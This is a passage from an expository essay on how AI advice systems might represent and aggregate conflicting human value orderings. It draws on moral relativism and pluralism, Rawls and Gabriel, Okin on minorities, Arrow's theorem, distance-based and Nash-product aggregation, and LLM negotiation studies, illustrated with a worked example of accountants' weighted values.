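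However, the neutral answers don't prove that the model treats everyone equally. It may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable reply but still favour some countries in decisions where nobody mentions nationality. Only testing those decisions could show whether it does.

Later evidence supports part of the criticism. Mahajan and colleagues confirmed on 24 models that neutral options greatly change the results, and *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites other work in which a model's apparent consistency depended on how researchers questioned it. But some findings are more stable. Zhang and colleagues reworded their high-pressure prompt for one model at three levels of urgency, and the shifts in its values correlated at 0.835 on average. In the CultureLens scenarios of Arif and colleagues, naming a country moved advice in the right direction on average, at least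 for documented norms.

Khan and colleagues say that cultural tests aren't fundamentally invalid and that the tests' assumptions may hold in particular circumstances. Their results are a good reason to reject any cultural ranking that rests on one wording and one answer format. The results are weaker evidence about today's models, which are newer than the five Khan and colleagues tested.

### A test procedure

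The firm can check whether a model follows its employees' priorities before relying on its advice:

1. **Set aside people.** Keep the answers of, say, 80 of the 400 employees out of everything used to write prompts, train the model or choose settings.
2. **Set aside topics.** Leave out whole subjects, such as hiring or gifts from clients, because new questions on a familiar subject are an easier test.
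3. **Reword the questions.** Ask each one in several ways, reverse the options, and include versions with a neutral option and with free advice. Use the same harness as in real use.
4. **Remove the profile.** Run the same questions with no profile, with only demographic information, and with another employee's profile.
5. **Compare the advice with people's choices.** Count how often the model recommends the option each person chose, and report the result separately for people with different priorities.

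Giving the model another employee's profile is an especially useful check. If its advice to Ada fits her equally well whether it is given her profile or Ben's, the model is responding to the presence of a profile rather than its contents.

In the population of 70 Dans and 30 Adas, a model that ignores the profile can be right 70% of the time. A model that uses profiles and is right 80% of the time might advise all 70 Dans correctly but only ten of the 30 Adas, so two thirds of the minority would still get the wrong advice. With 80 people and one decision each, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the firm should test each person on several decisions.

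Comparing the advice with real choices also tests the profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured whether advice expressed the priorities in a questionnaire, and explicitly did not try to predict what people would choose. In Re3Culture, questionnaires barely predicted people's priorities in concrete situations. A model could therefore follow Ben's profile perfectly and still give advice he would reject. If that happened often, the firm would need to ask Ben about each case, because better steering wouldn't help.

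## Deciding which orderings a machine should respect

A language model could follow an employee's profile perfectly and still give advice that the firm shouldn't allow. Suppose the profile puts a weight of 1 on loyalty and 0 on fairness and liberty. Staying silent about a friend who cheats then scores highest, at 0.9. The firm can measure those weights and get the model to apply them, but that doesn't show that the model should help the employee protect the friend. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats people's preferences as evidence about how an AI system should behave, but not as the final standard. It holds that a further procedure has to separate legitimate disagreement from preventable harm.

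### The argument from diversity to tolerance

Many people argue that because cultures rank values differently, nobody should interfere with another culture's ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes three claims that this argument runs together:

- *Descriptive relativism* is the claim that societies disagree deeply about morality, and that their disagreements are much more significant than their agreements.
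- *Metaethical relativism* is the claim that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the standards of some group.
- *Tolerance* is the claim that we shouldn't interfere with people who act on moral judgements we reject, if reason can't settle the disagreement.

Surveys can support only the descriptive claim, and their support is mixed because most countries rank Schwartz's values similarly on average. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* reports that some relativists go further and defend their theory on the grounds that it promotes tolerance by encouraging people to understand other cultures on their own terms.

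In *Interlude*, a 1972 chapter, Bernard Williams calls relativism "possibly the most absurd view" in moral philosophy. He means a popular version in which "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and what is right for a society is whatever helps it to function. Its supporters conclude that it is wrong to condemn or interfere with another society's values. This conclusion is inconsistent with the starting point because it uses "wrong" in a sense that applies to every society.

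Williams illustrates this with human sacrifice among the Ashanti of West Africa. The relativist starts from the claim that sacrifice was right for the Ashanti and concludes that outsiders should not have interfered. But the theory allows only a different and doubtful claim, that staying out was useful for the outsiders' own society.

Societies also disagree about how to treat other societies. Suppose one community values spreading its faith more than leaving its neighbours alone. A system that respected every ordering would have to help this community convert its neighbours while also protecting them from it.

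Williams argues only that the nature of morality does not rule out all interference between societies, not that societies should interfere with one another. He accepts that many have done so without understanding, and often brutally. He also notes that travellers sometimes discover that a practice they would have condemned at home is very different abroad. In a model, this discovery would correct the grounding and leave the weights unchanged.

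The philosopher David Wong tried to repair the argument by adding a moral premise. His *justification principle* holds that we shouldn't interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. If moral truth is relative, some of our justifications will depend on values they have no reason to accept, so the principle will rule out more interference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this gives a reason for tolerance only to people who accept the principle. A designer who wants a tolerant system therefore has to defend tolerance as a value in its own right, perhaps because people should run their own lives or because the designer's own judgement might be mistaken.

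### One correct ranking, several, or one for each society

*Universalists* about rankings hold that one ordering of values is correct for everyone. This claim is stronger than *moral objectivism*, the view that moral judgements are ordinarily true or false absolutely. An objectivist could believe that slavery is wrong everywhere and still think that fairness and loyalty have no fixed order. Objectivists usually attribute disagreement to factual or logical mistakes caused by influences such as prejudice and self-interest.

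A universalist who thought Ada's weights were correct would want the system to advise Ben to report his friend. The system would still need Ben's weights to predict that he would probably reject this advice, and to find reasons that might persuade him. Storing many orderings would also let the universalist test whether Ben's ordering differs from Ada's because he has made a mistake. If Ben learned all the relevant facts and his ordering stayed the same, a mistake would be a less plausible explanation.

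*Value pluralists* hold that there are several basic values and that no single ranking of them is correct. Isaiah Berlin thought that many values have no common measure, but he also held that some values are universal, and he rejected the label "relativist". W. D. Ross held that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, and must judge in each case which one matters most. A model built on Ross's view would need situated priorities, set case by case, more than a general ordering.

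A pluralist can accept several orderings as reasonable without accepting all of them. Someone who gives fairness no weight is ignoring something valuable. The firm could therefore accept any weights that give each of the three values at least 0.10. Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan would all pass, since their smallest weight is 0.15, but the employee who cares only about loyalty would not. The firm would have to argue for 0.10, because data on what employees want could not show that it is the right minimum.

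Pluralism also affects how a system should give advice. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) draws on Berlin, Williams and the political philosopher John Rawls to argue that a system should keep real conflicts of value visible instead of repeating the user's opinion. When the system advises Ada to report, it could add that a colleague who gave loyalty slightly more weight would reasonably choose a private warning.

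*Moral relativists* hold that an ordering can be correct only relative to a group. On Gilbert Harman's version, saying that people ought to do something implies that they have motivating reasons to do it, and such reasons usually come from an implicit agreement with others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that a few powerful members may have dictated the agreement. Weaker members might have been prudent to accept it, but that doesn't obviously give it moral authority.

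Wong's relativism is more limited. He thinks that more than one morality can be true, but that any true morality must promote both cooperation and individual flourishing. The true moralities often share values, such as individual rights and social utility, but prioritize them differently. A model with shared values and varying weights represents something close to this, so in practice a follower of Wong and a pluralist could build much the same system.

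Pluralists and relativists would differ over people who reject their own group's ordering. A pluralist can say that a dissenter is following another reasonable ordering. A relativist has to say which group's standards apply, and people belong to many groups. Someone's religion and country may take opposite positions on abortion. Williams adds that if we define a society partly by its values, it becomes trivially true that the society can't survive without them. When Welsh nationalists said that Welsh society depended on the Welsh language, they could give the impression that Welsh people would die out if they forgot it.

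### Agreement without a shared theory

A firm can't wait for philosophers to settle these questions, but Rawls offered a way to proceed without an answer. He started from *reasonable pluralism*, the fact that reasonable people hold incompatible religious, philosophical and moral views. He then asked how there can be "a just and stable society of free and equal citizens" who remain deeply divided, a question that *Artificial Persons* (2026) quotes.

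Rawls's answer was an *overlapping consensus*, in which people agree, each for their own reasons, on principles for a limited subject, such as how the state may use its power. He thought citizens should defend their political positions by appealing to these shared principles rather than to their private beliefs.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that even if someone discovered the true morality, evidence and reason alone would probably not persuade everyone else of it. Building it into powerful AI systems would therefore impose it on people who disagree. Gabriel proposes looking for principles that people with different beliefs could all accept as fair.

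The accountants can reach a small agreement of this kind. Suppose the firm proposes that its system should never recommend an option that scores below 0.2 for fairness. This excludes silence, which scores 0.1. Silence doesn't come first under any of the four sets of weights, so all four accountants could accept the rule. Ada might support it because covering for a friend is unfair, and Ben because he thinks a private warning does the friend more good. A similar rule for loyalty would exclude reporting, which also scores 0.1, and Ada would have good reason to object.

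Ben's support for the fairness rule may not last, however. His weights put the warning only slightly ahead of silence. Gabriel follows Rawls in requiring that people still endorse the principles after seeing them in practice. If Ben accepts the rule only because it requires no sacrifice from him in this case, the firm doesn't yet have a stable consensus.

Rawls also asks which rule people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. The accountants would have to choose without knowing whether they would be Ada, Ben or the friend who padded the expenses. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe. More tentatively, he suggests that they would want opportunities for human control and oppose large gaps between those who gain from the technology and those who lose.

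Gabriel considers human rights as a source of limits that apply everywhere. He thinks each society's own principles of justice are not enough, partly because a society may widely support an oppressive practice and partly because AI may operate across borders. People can endorse human rights for different reasons. Some think human life is sacred, some see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others think rights promote welfare.

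A right works like a minimum standard and removes options before the model applies the person's weights. Orderings can vary freely among the remaining options, but no weight can restore an option that has been removed.

How much the filter rules out depends on which rights it includes. Rights against violence have wide support but leave most everyday decisions open, including all three of the accountant's options. Rights to goods such as education and health care would give a system more guidance, but Gabriel says they have much less support in practice. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat individuals, so designers would have to work out what these rights require of a machine.

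Individual rights may also protect too little. Kymlicka (1998) argues in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* that a state can deprive a national minority of power without violating any member's civil or political rights. For example, it can encourage outsiders to settle in the minority's territory or redraw the boundaries of the province the minority controls. Language policy can have the same effect. An AI advice system would fail in a comparable way if it respected every user's rights but worked well only in the majority's language.

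### Whether the limits come from one culture

Every limit gives some value priority. The firm's fairness rule, for instance, puts a small amount of fairness above any amount of loyalty. Critics are therefore partly right if they object that these limits are one culture's ranking in disguise. But more than one culture can share a ranking, so it matters more whether people from other cultures have their own reasons to accept the limits.

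Overlapping consensus is vulnerable to this objection. Deveaux (2002) observes that Rawls's later work justifies his principles by how well they fit the beliefs of citizens in liberal democracies. People elsewhere could fairly ask why principles justified in this way should bind them. According to Gabriel, this tradition accepts that non-liberal societies may adopt their own principles through internal consensus. That answers the outsiders' question, but it gives up on a single set of limits for everyone. It also does little for people who reject the consensus in their own society.

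The evidence of a consensus on AI ethics has similar gaps. Gabriel cites a 2019 review by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 sets of guidelines, which found convergence on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy. But private companies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia were under-represented. The guidelines also differed on what the principles meant, so people could agree that fairness matters and still score the same option very differently on it. Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus might be premature.

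Human rights have faced the same objection for longer. In 1947, during the United Nations debate on universal rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that values are relative to culture and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's. One reply is that scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. People can therefore defend human rights from within those traditions, though this isn't evidence of how many people do.

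Another reply is to look at who raises the objection. Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, says that male elites often answer "But this is our culture" when women claim their rights. The final document of the 1995 United Nations conference on women in Beijing stated that states must protect all human rights whatever their cultural systems. Okin reads this as the view of thousands of Third World activists who were tired of cultural excuses for oppression.

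Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, objects that Okin judges minority cultures from a Western liberal point of view and relies largely on criminal cases in which defendants appealed to their culture. This is a good reason not to learn about a culture from its court cases. The objection is weaker against the Beijing document, since many of the women who supported it were criticising their own societies.

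The critics also need a value that applies across cultures. If they say it is wrong to impose one culture's ranking on another, they are making the kind of claim Williams found in the relativist's conclusion. They can defend this claim, but they can't derive it from the fact that cultures differ. The case for limits is strongest where people from many traditions support them for their own reasons, as they do with protection from violence. A designer should be less confident about a longer list of limits.

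### Minorities inside a community

A system that follows a community's ordering of values can override the members who reject that ordering. Political philosophers have debated a similar problem with group rights, which are special legal protections for minority cultures.

Kymlicka supports group rights because a culture gives its members meaningful options for how to live. *The Problem with Liberalism* quotes his condition that liberals can endorse minority rights only if those rights are consistent with individual freedom. He therefore generally denies group rights to cultures that restrict their members' basic liberties. He makes an exception for national minorities such as indigenous peoples, whom he wouldn't require to be liberal internally.

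Okin argues that this condition misses most discrimination against women, because that discrimination happens at home. A community may let women vote and hold office while their families decide whom they marry and whether they finish school. Okin cites Laurie Olsen's study of immigrants at a Californian high school. The boys tended to feel they could choose between two cultures, while families expected the girls to preserve the original one.

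Chandran Kukathas, another liberal philosopher, would leave such groups alone, although he thinks the state should annul a forced marriage if the woman asks it to. Okin replies that a family can make it extremely hard for a daughter to ask. The daughter's silence may also mean that she lacks power or has learned from childhood to think of herself as inferior, so it is poor evidence that she agrees.

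Culture can limit members' choices in less obvious ways too. Kymlicka accepts that when a tribe owns its land in common, its members find it harder to borrow because they have less property to offer as security. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, answers that most members will have no property they can sell, which shuts them out of the surrounding market economy altogether.

Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, thinks that Okin judges cultures too narrowly. He considers it a mistake to make a culture's rights depend mainly on how it treats women, because a culture also gives people a community, a sense of continuity between generations and a way of finding meaning in life. He adds that a community under constant attack may unite in its own defence and refuse to change. These are good reasons to help people keep their culture, but they don't settle whose version of it a system should store.

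That problem begins when the modeller collects the data. Philosophie InDebate quotes Okin's remark that the more powerful men are usually "in a position to determine and articulate the group's beliefs, practices, and interests". A firm that asked community leaders for a value profile would probably get the leaders' own ordering. Dissent's *Feminism and Me* similarly argues that if excluded women don't share an understanding of, say, education, that understanding belongs to the dominant group and not to the whole society.

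Averaging the results of even a perfectly representative survey can hide a minority. Suppose 60 members of a community have Ben's weights and 40 have Cleo's. The average weights are 0.42 for loyalty, 0.39 for liberty and 0.19 for fairness, so loyalty ranks first in the community's profile, although 40 members rank it last. Storing both types would keep the minority in the model. The modeller should also compare the answers of women and men, and of younger and older people. Okin warns that older women often help to enforce the customs that restrict younger ones, so a single figure for all women might not be enough.

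### When a person's ordering conflicts with the profile

Suppose Ada's profile lists a community whose average weights are the same as Ben's, and the system also knows Ada's own weights. The system's advice depends on whether it follows her weights or the community's average.

| What the system follows | Report | Warn privately | Stay silent | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's weights | 0.625 | 0.595 | 0.36 | Report |
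| An equal mix of the two | 0.46 | 0.645 | 0.52 | Warn |
| The community's weights | 0.295 | 0.695 | 0.68 | Warn |

When the two sets of weights are mixed, the community's set needs a share of only just over 7% to change the result and make the private warning win.

Under partial pooling, the community's average would matter less as Ada answered more questions. If the system kept giving that average a fixed weight even after it had enough answers to estimate her priorities well, the weight would no longer make up for missing data and would instead give the community a say in her decision.

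One possible defence of that vote is that Ada owes her community something in return for the loyalty it has shown her all her life. This concerns how disloyal reporting would be, so it belongs in the grounding. Ada can account for it by lowering reporting's loyalty score, currently 0.1, and the system can then apply her own weights. If she asks what her community would expect of her, the system should tell her, but make clear that the answer describes the community's priorities and not hers.

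Ada's ordering may not be the only one that counts, because the decision also affects the friend and the firm. An aggregation rule could combine several people's orderings, but the system should present the result as a compromise, not as what Ada values.

The stakes are higher in the families Okin describes. A girl of 17 might ask an advice system whether to leave school and marry the man her parents have chosen. The profile names a community that puts loyalty to family first, but she puts liberty first. If the system followed the community's ordering, it would add to the pressure she already faces at home. Her parents might also control the account and have written the profile themselves.

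The advice should follow her own ordering, but the system shouldn't assume she wants to leave her community. Okin notes that most of the immigrant girls valued their cultural roots highly, even though the restrictions distressed them. A useful answer would cover how refusing could harm her, whether she could postpone the decision, and where she could get help.

### What a designer has to state openly

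A designer should say publicly whose ordering governs each kind of decision. The accountant's firm could state that its advice about personal choices follows each employee's own ordering and uses community averages only as a first guess. Company policy would determine what happens to a friend after a report. Employees could then tell whether the advice reflects their own priorities or the firm's.

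The designer also has to say who can change an ordering. Employees should be able to see and correct their own profiles, and no manager or relative should be able to edit them secretly. Changing the limits should require a slower, public procedure, because anyone who could switch them off alone would not be bound by them. The limits should still be open to revision because, as Gabriel points out, past societies accepted serious injustices and people today may be making similar mistakes.

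Finally, the designer should list the limits that no ordering may override, with the reasons for each and the people who agreed to it. If the firm adopts the fairness minimum of 0.2, its system will never recommend silence, even to the employee who cares only about loyalty. It will advise him to warn the friend privately, because warning scores 0.7 for loyalty and reporting scores 0.1. It should also explain that his own priorities favoured silence but the firm's rule excluded it.

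## Acting for people whose orderings conflict

An advice system can use Ada's weights when advising Ada and Ben's when advising Ben. But the firm's handbook can have only one rule about padded expenses, and any rule will go against somebody's priorities.

### When one decision has to serve everyone

People can each have their own answer when one person's answer doesn't restrict anyone else's, as with career advice. A town needs a single energy policy because everyone lives with the same wind turbines. Some decisions fall in between. Two branches of the firm could have different expenses rules if their staff rarely worked together, but two accountants at neighbouring desks probably couldn't, because the friend's punishment would depend on which of them opened the file.

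Developers sometimes make a decision on behalf of a group without noticing. Halpern and Micha (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that merging conflicting judgements into a single collective preference settles the trade-offs between values and hides how this was done. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) adds that existing training methods often treat disagreement as noise. If the firm trained one advice model on all its employees' choices, it would be using an aggregation rule, even if nobody had chosen one.

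### A majority cycle over values

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo start writing the handbook by voting on which value matters most, comparing two values at a time.

| Vote | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness or loyalty | Fairness | Loyalty | Fairness | Fairness, 2 to 1 |
| Loyalty or liberty | Loyalty | Loyalty | Liberty | Loyalty, 2 to 1 |
| Liberty or fairness | Fairness | Liberty | Liberty | Liberty, 2 to 1 |

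A majority can prefer fairness to loyalty, loyalty to liberty, and liberty to fairness, even when each person's ranking is consistent. In that case, if the group held only two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining value, the value that entered last would always win. Whoever chose the order of the votes could then choose the result.

Now suppose they skip the values and vote on what to do about the friend. The table gives each person's totals.

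| Option | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Sum | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.625 | 0.295 | 0.48 | 1.40 | 0.295 |
| Warn privately | 0.595 | 0.695 | 0.71 | 2.00 | 0.595 |
| Stay silent | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 1.50 | 0.36 |

Two of the three people prefer the warning to reporting, and all three prefer it to silence. The warning also has the highest total score, and its lowest individual score is higher than the lowest for either alternative. They can agree on a warning without agreeing on which value comes first.

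Combining rankings of values is therefore a different task from combining rankings of options. The warning does well because it serves all three values tolerably, but a vote on the values doesn't take that into account. If the firm only needs to settle this case, it should compare the options.

Votes on options can cycle too. Suppose the firm can pay for one of three training courses, and each course scores 1 on a different value and 0 on the other two. Each person's total for a course equals their weight for its value, so the votes form the same cycle. The courses also tie on the sum of people's totals (1.00) and on the lowest total (0.15), so those rules don't settle the choice either.

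The firm still needs a collective value system if the handbook has to cover cases nobody has thought of yet. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, propose choosing the value system whose ranking of actions is as close as possible to the rankings people reach on their own, a principle they call *minimal decision divergence*. Averaging the three accountants' weights doesn't achieve this, because the resulting ranking puts silence above reporting and contradicts three of their nine pairwise comparisons. The ranking from Dan's weights puts reporting second and silence third, and contradicts only two.

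### Arrow's theorem

A better voting rule can't remove the problem altogether. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that when there are at least three things to rank and at least two people ranking them, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete and consistent collective ranking.
- If everyone ranks one thing above another, so does the collective ranking.
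- The collective ranking of two things depends only on how people rank those two (*independence*).
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Majority voting on pairs fails the second condition, as the cycle shows, and other rules fail other conditions. Suppose each accountant gives two points to their top value, one to the next and none to the last. Fairness, loyalty and liberty then tie at three points each. If the firm removes liberty and each accountant gives one point to whichever remaining value they rank higher, fairness beats loyalty by two points to one. The rule fails independence because fairness and loyalty no longer tie, even though nobody has changed their mind about either. A modeller who chooses the list of values may therefore also influence how they rank.

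By the theorem, every rule fails for some combination of rankings, but many combinations cause no trouble. If Dan took Cleo's place, majority voting would give a consistent order, with fairness first, loyalty second and liberty third.

Arrow's rules also use only rankings. Abia and colleagues point to Amartya Sen's extension of Arrow's framework, which allows for strength of preference and comparisons between people. Sen showed that the comparisons are essential, because Arrow's impossibility result still holds if each person's preferences have numerical values that can't be compared with anyone else's.

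Adding up people's scores relies on this comparison. In the vote on training courses, the three sums were equal, but Ada's favourite course would have won if her scale had run from 0 to 1.1 instead of from 0 to 1. Requiring everyone's weights to add up to 1 prevents this. That requirement is a convention for giving people equal influence and doesn't show that they care equally. Sometimes the comparison hardly matters. Ada's scale would have to be more than 21 times as long as the others' before reporting had a higher sum than the warning.

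### Consensus by distance

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the collective value system that lies closest to everybody's own. For a single weight, the method picks the number $x$ that minimises

$$\left(\sum_i s_i\,|x_i - x|^p\right)^{1/p},$$

where $x_i$ is person $i$'s weight and $s_i$ is that person's influence. The number $p$ sets how much large distances count. At $p = 1$, the method minimises the total distance, which gives the median. At $p = 2$, it gives the average. As $p$ grows without limit, only the largest distance matters, and the answer is halfway between the two extremes.

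Suppose five employees with equal influence give fairness weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8.

| $p$ | Collective weight | Total distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| ∞ | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.30 |

The first rule favours the three people who agree, and the person at 0.8 could move to 1.0 without changing the result. The last rule favours whoever is furthest from the others, and the three people at 0.2 have no more influence than one person would. The average falls between these two results, and every person's position affects it.

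Lera-Leri and colleagues call $p = 1$ utilitarian and $p = ∞$ egalitarian, but the first label can mislead. If people share a grounding, adding up their totals ranks the options exactly as their average weights would, so a utilitarian who wants the highest sum of totals should use 0.34 rather than 0.20.

The egalitarian label can also mislead, because the person furthest from the others isn't always the worst off. In an example from Abia and colleagues, a city votes on how to spend its budget. People who need ramps instead of stairs may be too few to win, so a rule that gives outliers more influence would help them. The same rule would help a small group whose only aim was to sabotage the vote. The formula treats both groups the same, so somebody has to decide which outliers deserve the extra influence. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) likewise treats the choice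 of an aggregation method as a value judgement that can benefit some people over others.

Lera-Leri and colleagues combine people's groundings (their interpretations of each value) before combining their priorities. If people disagree about whether guns increase security, for example, averaging their opposite interpretations of security can produce one that nobody holds.

It is therefore worth checking first whether people disagree only about priorities. Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues (2016) do this for value-based argumentation in *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*. They ask whether one shared set of attacks between arguments, combined with a different value ordering for each person, could explain which attacks each person accepts. If it couldn't, some of the disagreement must have another source, such as how people interpret the arguments.

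Lera-Leri and colleagues illustrated their method with data from 34 countries in the European Values Study, using two values, religiosity and permissiveness. They set each country's weight for religiosity to the share of its people who consider religion important. When every country had equal influence, the collective weight for religiosity was 0.504 at $p = 1$ and 0.580 at $p = ∞$. The second figure is the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and Czechia (0.22), and the other 32 countries have no effect on it.

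The same $p$ can also affect the two parts of a value system differently. When countries were weighted by population, $p = 2.5$ gave a result closer to the egalitarian end for the groundings but closer to the utilitarian end for the priorities. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* therefore advises decision-makers to look at how the result changes with $p$ before choosing a value.

### Several agreements instead of one

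If no single set of weights represents people well, a modeller can look for several. Clustering people by weights learned from their choices is one way. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues propose another, in which each person also states how far they are willing to move. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Link two people if the distances between their groundings and between their weights are within both people's limits.
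2. Move each person's position partly towards the people they are linked to and partly back towards where they started.
3. Check the links again, dropping pairs that are now too far apart and adding pairs that have come close enough.
4. Repeat until the positions settle. Everyone who is still connected shares one value system.

People exchange information only with those they are linked to, so no central computer has to store everyone's values. That could protect privacy, but the experiments didn't test it, because they let every participant's program look for links among all the others.

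The method measures how satisfied person $i$ is with a group's weights by

$$u_i(w) = -\sum_v \left(\frac{w_v - w_{i,v}}{1 - w_{i,v}}\right)^2.$$

A person gets the best possible score, 0, when the group adopts their own weights. Because of the denominator, the same gap in weights lowers a person's score more on the values they care about most. If the group's fairness weight is 0.10 below Ada's 0.60, her score drops by 0.063. A gap of the same size lowers Dan's score by only 0.028, because his fairness weight is 0.40.

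The limits may protect people less than they seem to, because the published rule compares people's current positions with one another, not with where they started. Suppose four people start at 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 on a single weight, each with a limit of 0.12. Each is close enough to the next to be linked, so all four could end up in one group. Wherever that group settled, at least one person would have moved by 0.15 or more.

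Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. The first came from a 2020 Participatory Value Evaluation, a consultation in which residents of the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân judged six energy policies and gave their reasons. This dataset covered 876 people and five values, including cost-effectiveness and self-determination. The second was the European Values Study, with one value system for each country. The researchers set the limits themselves at the quartiles of the distances between participants.

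| Limit on movement | Groups of Dutch residents | Groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 45 | 11 |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | Not tested |

The tightest limit put most of the Dutch residents in one large group and left many others in groups of one. With eight groups, the average distance between members' weights was 0.08, compared with 0.25 when everyone was in one group. One group ranked becoming the sustainable energy provider for the whole country as the best policy, and another ranked it last.

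The two groups of countries were also plausible. One was mainly Eastern European, plus Italy and Portugal, and leaned towards religiosity. The other was mainly Western European and leaned towards permissiveness. The article says the religious group judged divorce and same-sex parents more favourably, but the country figures in Lera-Leri and colleagues show the opposite, so the labels are probably swapped.

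Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report much better satisfaction scores than the distance method achieved, but the comparison favours their method in two ways. Their method maximises this score within each group, whereas the distance method minimised a different quantity. Dividing people into more groups also nearly always brings them closer to their group's average. With the five fairness weights above, the squared distances from the overall average add up to 0.272. Moving the person at 0.8 into a separate group reduces the total to 0.0075, although nobody has changed their mind and the five still have no common rule.

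A fairer test would compare the method with ordinary clustering into the same number of groups, and include a survey of whether people accept the result. Nobody asked the Dutch residents how far they would compromise on their priorities, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have agreed to any compromise.

Several agreements are most useful when more than one decision can be made. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas if each group is concentrated in one area. If the groups are spread evenly, the municipality still has to choose one policy, but it knows which eight positions to reconcile.

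### Sum, product or worst-off person

When one decision has to serve everyone, the usual method is to add up people's totals. An alternative is to multiply them. This is the *Nash product*, which comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining. If $u_a(c)$ is what group $a$ gets from choice $c$, and $b_a$ is the group's size, the two rules pick the choice with the highest value of

$$\sum_a b_a\,u_a(c) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \prod_a u_a(c)^{b_a}.$$

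The product falls sharply if any group gets very little, so maximising it favours compromises that give everybody something. This is less extreme than considering only the worst-off group. Suppose one plan gives three equal groups 40 each, and another gives one group 30 and the others 90 each. The second plan has the larger product, but the first is better under the worst-off rule because no group gets less than 40.

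Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which rule matches people's judgements. They asked American adults to choose the best compromise between three proposals from a local health department, each affecting three groups of the same size. In one scenario, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
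|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

In scenarios where the two rules favoured different proposals, participants who saw only the numbers chose the product's proposal in 116 of 216 answers and the sum's in 37. Charts strengthened this preference, with 145 to 165 answers for the product, even when the chart was designed to display the sum. Participants also preferred the product to the worst-off rule and to versions of the sum with a penalty for inequality.

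The results with charts are the better evidence, because many participants without a chart seem to have found the numbers confusing. When both rules recommended the same proposal, these participants chose it in only 56 of 132 answers.

However, the design probably helped the product, because a group's worst possible outcome in the main scenarios was a gain of 1, which is almost nothing. The product's ranking also depends on where the scale starts. If every group already saved $100 a visit and the department counted the whole saving, the product would be about 4.08 million for proposal two and 3.44 million for proposal three, so it would then agree with the sum. An advantage of the product over the sum is that stretching one group's scale doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every option's product by the same factor.

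The two rules often lead to the same choice. In existing data, Moore and colleagues found that the rules led to different choices in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from a collection of moral dilemmas, and in 89 of 12,600 from the Moral Machine. For the accountants, the warning has the highest product as well as the highest sum. A compromise that people think is good isn't necessarily just, but a firm that wants its staff to accept a rule has reason to care what they think. The participants were all in the United States, and people elsewhere may judge compromises differently.

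### Negotiation between language models

Negotiation lets the parties propose something new, whereas a rule only combines the positions they already hold. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained eight language models on World Values Survey answers, one each for Iraq, the United States, Russia, Mexico, China, Denmark, Spain and Thailand. They then had pairs of models negotiate over contentious topics on behalf of their cultures.

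Each model starts with a few guidelines that express its culture's position, and gives each a weight. A proposal scores well if it stays close to the model's original position, is close to the other side's current position, and doesn't repeat earlier proposals. These criteria count in the ratio 5:5:2. In each round, the program finds a *Nash equilibrium* (different from the Nash product), a set of weights where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Each model then searches for a new guideline that would do better against the other side's position, and the negotiation ends when neither finds one.

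Zhang and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. In one, each model revised its answer once after considering the other culture. In the other, the models debated freely.

| Method | Acceptance | Original values kept |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 83.88% | 56.43% |
| One revision | 38.87% | 50.04% |
| Debate | 41.00% | 50.00% |

In debates between the American and Thai models, the outcome drifted towards the American position, whereas negotiated outcomes were about equally far from both starting points. Letting models talk freely can therefore produce agreement by moving the weaker side towards the stronger one.

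The 84% acceptance figure measures how much the gap narrowed between the two models in how well each could predict the other's text, not the share of people who accepted an agreement. The published formula divides the final gap by the initial one, which would make a lower figure better, so the percentages probably show the reduction. The negotiation also rewards similar wording directly, so it is unsurprising that the texts became more alike. People from the eight countries would have to read the agreements before anyone could call them a consensus between cultures.

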